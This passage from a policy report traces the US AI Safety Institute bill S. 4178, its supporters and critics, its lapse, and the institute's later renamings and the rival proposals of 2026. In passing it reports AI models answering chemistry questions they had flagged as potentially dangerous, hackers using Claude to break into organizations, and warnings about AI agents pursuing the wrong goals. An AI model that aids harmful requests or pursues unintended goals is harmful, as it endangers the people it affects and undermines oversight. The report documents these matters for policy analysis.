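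On 21 October, ITI and ARI (2024), the same trade association and advocacy group, wrote again, asking the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate to authorize the institute before the end of the year. This time they named S. 4178 and a House bill, H.R. 9497, and urged the two chambers to agree on a final version. They also asked that the institute get "the necessary resources", which S. 4178 did not authorize. The list of signatories had grown to 66 and now included Anthropic and Google. That month the Software & Information Industry Association also wrote to ask for both bills in a year-end package on AI (SIIA (2024)).

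The range of signatories weakens the claim that the institute was a project of a few dominant companies. Small developers would have had little reason to ask for rules designed to shut them out. The July signatories also argued that the institute mattered most to businesses without the means to develop their own tests. The bill would have let start-ups ignore the institute's guidance without penalty, so large companies would have gained a regulatory advantage only if the guidance had later become binding.

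But the letters do not refute Cruz. Some of the small signatories had a commercial interest in testing standards. BABL AI audits algorithms, and Trustible sells AI governance software. A large developer might also have preferred a voluntary institute to a regulator with real powers. The letters are good evidence of what these organizations wanted Congress to do, but not of why they wanted it or whether their signatures influenced any senator.

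### China and foreign influence

Cruz argued that overly broad regulation would drive innovation "across the Pacific to China", and that Beijing was happy to let Congress handicap American companies. Supporters also cited foreign competition, but as a reason to back the institute. Cantwell said the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union had set up similar institutes, and that the United States should lead. ITI and ARI warned that the United States would otherwise "risk letting other countries write the rules". Cantwell also wanted what she called a "technology NATO", in which democracies would promote common positions, such as opposition to government back doors.

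Cruz accepted part of this reasoning. In his opening statement he praised another bill on the agenda, by Senators Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn, for addressing China's influence in international standards bodies. If American influence there matters, an agency that can supply well-tested methods should be useful. But Cruz did not show that voluntary tests would slow American companies down, and the supporters did not show that the institute needed a statute to have influence abroad.

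Cruz saw working with foreign institutes as a risk in itself. In the November letter, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to provide records on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, by 12 December. He believed the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal.

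The Centre was hosting a conference in San Francisco that week with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also noted that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and joined the American institute's consortium, and that its staff had lobbied in Washington. NIST had cited the Centre's work several times in draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and Cruz expected the guidance to act as "a regulatory framework".

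These facts show that the Centre had some influence on American policy, but not that it broke the law. The act applies to those whose work a foreign principal directs, controls or largely funds. Cruz documented a research collaboration with the British institute, which is a different relationship. He also described the Centre as the foreign principal, although the duty to register falls on the agent. And he called the British institute the UK's "AI regulator", although it tests models and does research but has no regulatory powers.

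### Dangers that had not happened

In his opening statement, Cruz said the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that "we've never actually seen such damage". He was right that AI had not caused a catastrophe on that scale by July 2024. Cantwell replied that AI threats were already present. But her examples, insurers and Uber using personal data to raise prices, were about consumer protection, which was not among the institute's functions.

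Groups worried about catastrophic risk made a more relevant case. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, said in the group's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) that S. 4178 and three other bills would add necessary safeguards without hindering innovation. On 21 November, the day Cruz wrote to Garland, eleven groups urged congressional leaders to act on S. 4178 and other bills. In their letter, which SIIA (2024) published, they warned of AI-powered fraud, hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and of autonomous AI agents that might pursue the wrong goals.

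The absence of past damage is a weak argument against testing, because tests are meant to find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. It is a better argument against costly mandates, which S. 4178 did not contain. Cruz also made an exception for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which he named as a risk the country could guard against now, and these were the priority of the bill's testbeds.

Cyberattacks have since provided the clearest evidence of harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. In July 2026 the White House created a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on cybersecurity issues discovered by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The harm is far from the "annihilation of the human race"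 that Cruz had mocked, but it makes his claim that the dangers were theoretical a much less persuasive reason to do without a testing body.

By May 2026, some companies and conservatives had moved well beyond the positions of 2024. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give the renamed institute early access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that Humans First, a conservative group, asked President Trump the same month for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before their release. S. 4178 would not have required such testing or approval.

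## How the bill died and what became of the institute

S. 4178 came out of the Commerce Committee with little of the session left. After the August recess, senators returned for about three weeks in September, then left to campaign. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*, an update from Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the week of 25 September the last for legislation before the election. That left only the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that lawmakers were preparing for a busy one.

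### The last weeks of the 118th Congress

On 5 November 2024 Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate, which put Cruz in line to chair the Commerce Committee. The institute's opponents now only had to wait two months. Republicans who supported it, such as Young, had to ask colleagues to make the Biden administration's institute permanent just before their own party could decide its future.

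Senate procedure made it easy to delay a bill. The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. The leaders ask every office whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes without debate or a recorded vote. A senator can place a hold by telling the party leader that they intend to object. The bill can still pass, but much more slowly, because the majority leader has to find 60 votes to end debate on taking up the bill, and usually 60 again to end debate on the bill itself. Each step can take days. In December 2024, Majority Leader Schumer, a co-sponsor of S. 4178, was spending floor time on judges, the defense bill and government funding.

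The annual defense authorization act offered a way around this, because Congress passes it every year and party leaders often let unrelated bills be added to it. Trade groups had asked for the institute to be included in a year-end package. But by custom, the senior members of both parties on the responsible committee have to agree to such additions, so Cruz would have had a say here too. The final defense act, which the Senate passed on 18 December, did not establish the institute. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 the same day.

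Her report put the bill on the Senate's calendar as No. 725, which made it eligible for a vote but did not schedule one. The Senate finished its votes for the year three days later, after passing a funding law that also left the institute out. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, when the 118th Congress ended. Because the report was filed so late, it looks more like an effort to complete the paperwork than an attempt to pass the bill.

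Cruz had a motive to object and, like any senator, the power to do so, but that is not evidence that he did. The U.S. Senate's listing for the bill shows only its introduction and the committee's report. It would not show a private hold, a leader's decision not to schedule the bill, or a failed negotiation over the defense act. No objection was needed to stop the bill in the last three days, because too little time remained to pass it and the House had not considered it either.

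### The House bill

The House had its own bill, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The American Institute of Physics's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records that it was introduced on 9 September 2024, with three Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors, and that the House Science Committee approved it two days later. It lists no later action. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers.

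| | H.R. 9497 | S. 4178 as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Mission | Measurement science, voluntary practices and standards, and public understanding of AI reliability, security and safety | Help with voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | None authorized |
| Special hiring authority | 15 experts, until 2029 | 30 experts, until 2035 |
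| Testbeds with the national laboratories | None | Yes, for seven years |
| Life of the new body | Six years | No end date |
| Information from companies | No government may use it to regulate the company that gave it | Confidential, with no bar on regulatory use |
| New enforcement power | None | None |

The House bill put the word "safety" in the mission but not the name, while the Senate substitute had it only in the name. The Future of Life Institute preferred the House's mission and its requirement for a yearly report on the center's budget, but thought $10 million was too little for the work. It preferred the Senate's testbeds and longer hiring authority.

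The clause on company information was the largest difference in legal effect. It would have given companies more reason to hand over unreleased models, because regulators could not have used the results against them. But if the center had found a serious danger, the clause would also have stopped federal and state officials from acting on that finding. The Future of Life Institute called the clause "highly risky" for that reason.

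These differences probably did not decide the outcome. Legislators routinely bargain over money, staffing and names, and neither bill gave NIST power over companies. Section 304, on AI policies touching race and sex, would have been harder to settle, because the House bill had no equivalent and most of that bill's co-sponsors were Democrats. But neither chamber passed its bill, so they never had to agree on a common text.

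### A new administration and a new name

When President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the institute stayed open but lost the instructions behind much of its work. It took no part in the Paris AI summit early that year, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described it as bracing for changes. According to the same report, an early draft of the announcement kept most of the institute's duties, including its international work.

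On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Cruz had made a similar argument in 2024. According to NIST (2025), the center would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying, a week before the announcement, that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and adding, "we're not going to regulate it."

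MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The center largely kept the institute's methods of voluntary agreements, tests and guidelines, but its priorities changed more. The department told it to concentrate on security, examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

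In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the center a larger role than its 2024 critics would have liked. The plan called for the center to test leading American models for national security risks, examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and help other agencies run their own evaluations.

An executive order signed the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Like section 304, it opposes diversity policies, but it uses federal purchasing to influence how vendors build the models they sell to the government and does not apply to sales to private customers. Still, a contract condition gives officials more leverage over a model's output than NIST's voluntary guidance did, and Cruz had said he feared that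 kind of leverage.

### The center in late 2026

In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By mid-October, CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

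The institute's work has continued through both renamings. In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, announced a research agreement with it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, which came out 20 months later. It is a set of 600 questions about chemistry, a subject the government chose, and the answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The institute was able to do this sort of work, which S. 4178 described, without a statute.

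The center has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. Such an agreement could make voluntary tests commercially important, much as Cruz predicted, although the purchasing agency now answers to a president he supports.

The center's standing is weaker than this list of work suggests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took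 over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

NIST has still issued guidance under the CAISI name, including a draft on measuring how much AI improves a user's abilities, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Congress's questions, which began in August, were about the center's reports on how safely particular systems performed. For anyone trying to judge a model, losing those reports matters more than losing guidance would. Similarly, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August officials finished the White House's own voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it.

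Control of the center is also moving. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The AP reported that some critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring prominence and money.

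S. 4178 would have given the critics a law to rely on, because it placed the institute inside NIST. But it would not have stopped the turnover of directors, raised the institute's budget or required it to publish its findings on particular models.

### The bill's return in 2026

On 26 February 2026 Young introduced a new version, S. 3952, with Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. The same four had introduced the 2024 bill, but a Republican led the new one. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses the name Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation instead of AI Safety Institute. The administration abandoned the new name seven months later. The word "safety" no longer appears in the bill's name for the body, its mission or its functions.

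The mission is otherwise the same as in the 2024 substitute. The seven old functions remain, with small changes, and ten are new. Two of the new ones restore some of the institute's role in the gravest risks, which the substitute had left mostly to the testbeds. They cover safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The center would also write a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents, study weak points in the supply of semiconductors, and look for ways to use AI against fraud. It would also keep a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, a task that has little to do with testing.

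Several of the additions closely follow the AI Action Plan. They include resources for agencies to run their own evaluations, meetings twice a year on how to build evaluations, data quality standards for scientific fields and, in the testbed program, a hackathon to find security flaws. The sponsors were proposing to write into law tasks a Republican administration had already set itself. This was probably easier to defend to Republican colleagues than a statute for an institute created under Biden.

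The new bill drops the section on prohibited AI policies, including its agency-wide ban on equity recommendations. Losing the section mattered less to conservatives than it would have in 2024, because Trump had since revoked the Biden order and issued his own on ideological bias. The sponsors kept a section on certifications and audits of temporary fellows. Cruz attacked the 2024 bill, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison of that year's bills attributes both provisions to him, as his amendments 4 and 5.

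S. 3952 would still give NIST no new enforcement authority, and the section on the center authorizes no money. It also repeats the rule that only the company and the center may see material the company calls confidential. Taken literally, the rule would prevent White House officials from reading such material even if they were supervising the center's staff.

### Cruz as chairman and the competing proposals

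Cruz has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025, so he decides whether S. 3952 comes up for a vote there. He has focused mainly on limiting state AI laws. In 2025 he promoted a budget bill provision to discourage states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that he recently called for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

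Cruz has also moved towards a kind of legislation that he condemned in 2024. In September 2026 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, in talks prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation over AI risks (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senators were considering a duty of care for developers and a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

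S. 4178 contained nothing so strong. The power under discussion belonged to the secretary, but the center would be the obvious part of the Commerce Department to judge a developer's proof. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

House members worked on two forms of a statute for the center. One was a broad draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would write the center into law, set rules for the most advanced models and suspend many state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls it the Great American AI Act and reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft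 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's narrower bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient, though it was an improvement on the Senate's 2024 bill. He proposed authorizing $100 million a year and ending the cap on expert hires, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the funding level later.

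On 7 October, Cantwell released a framework that went further than any of these, though it had no legislative text. NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, and government and outside testers would continuously check those models. Independent auditors would confirm compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. An aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal.

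Cantwell, the chief sponsor of the voluntary bill, now wants binding rules, which gives some support to Cruz's warning in 2024 that voluntary standards would lead to mandatory ones. But she is asking Congress to vote on them openly, while Cruz had warned of agencies imposing them without such a vote. She cites the growing risk from advanced systems, a concern that also brought Cruz into the September talks.

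None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, as S. 4178 did. Obernolte's bill and S. 3952 would then need sponsors to sign on again and committees to vote again, while the Senate safety draft and Cantwell's framework would start from their latest text. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cantwell is likely to take the committee's chair back from Cruz. Any bill she gets through Congress will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
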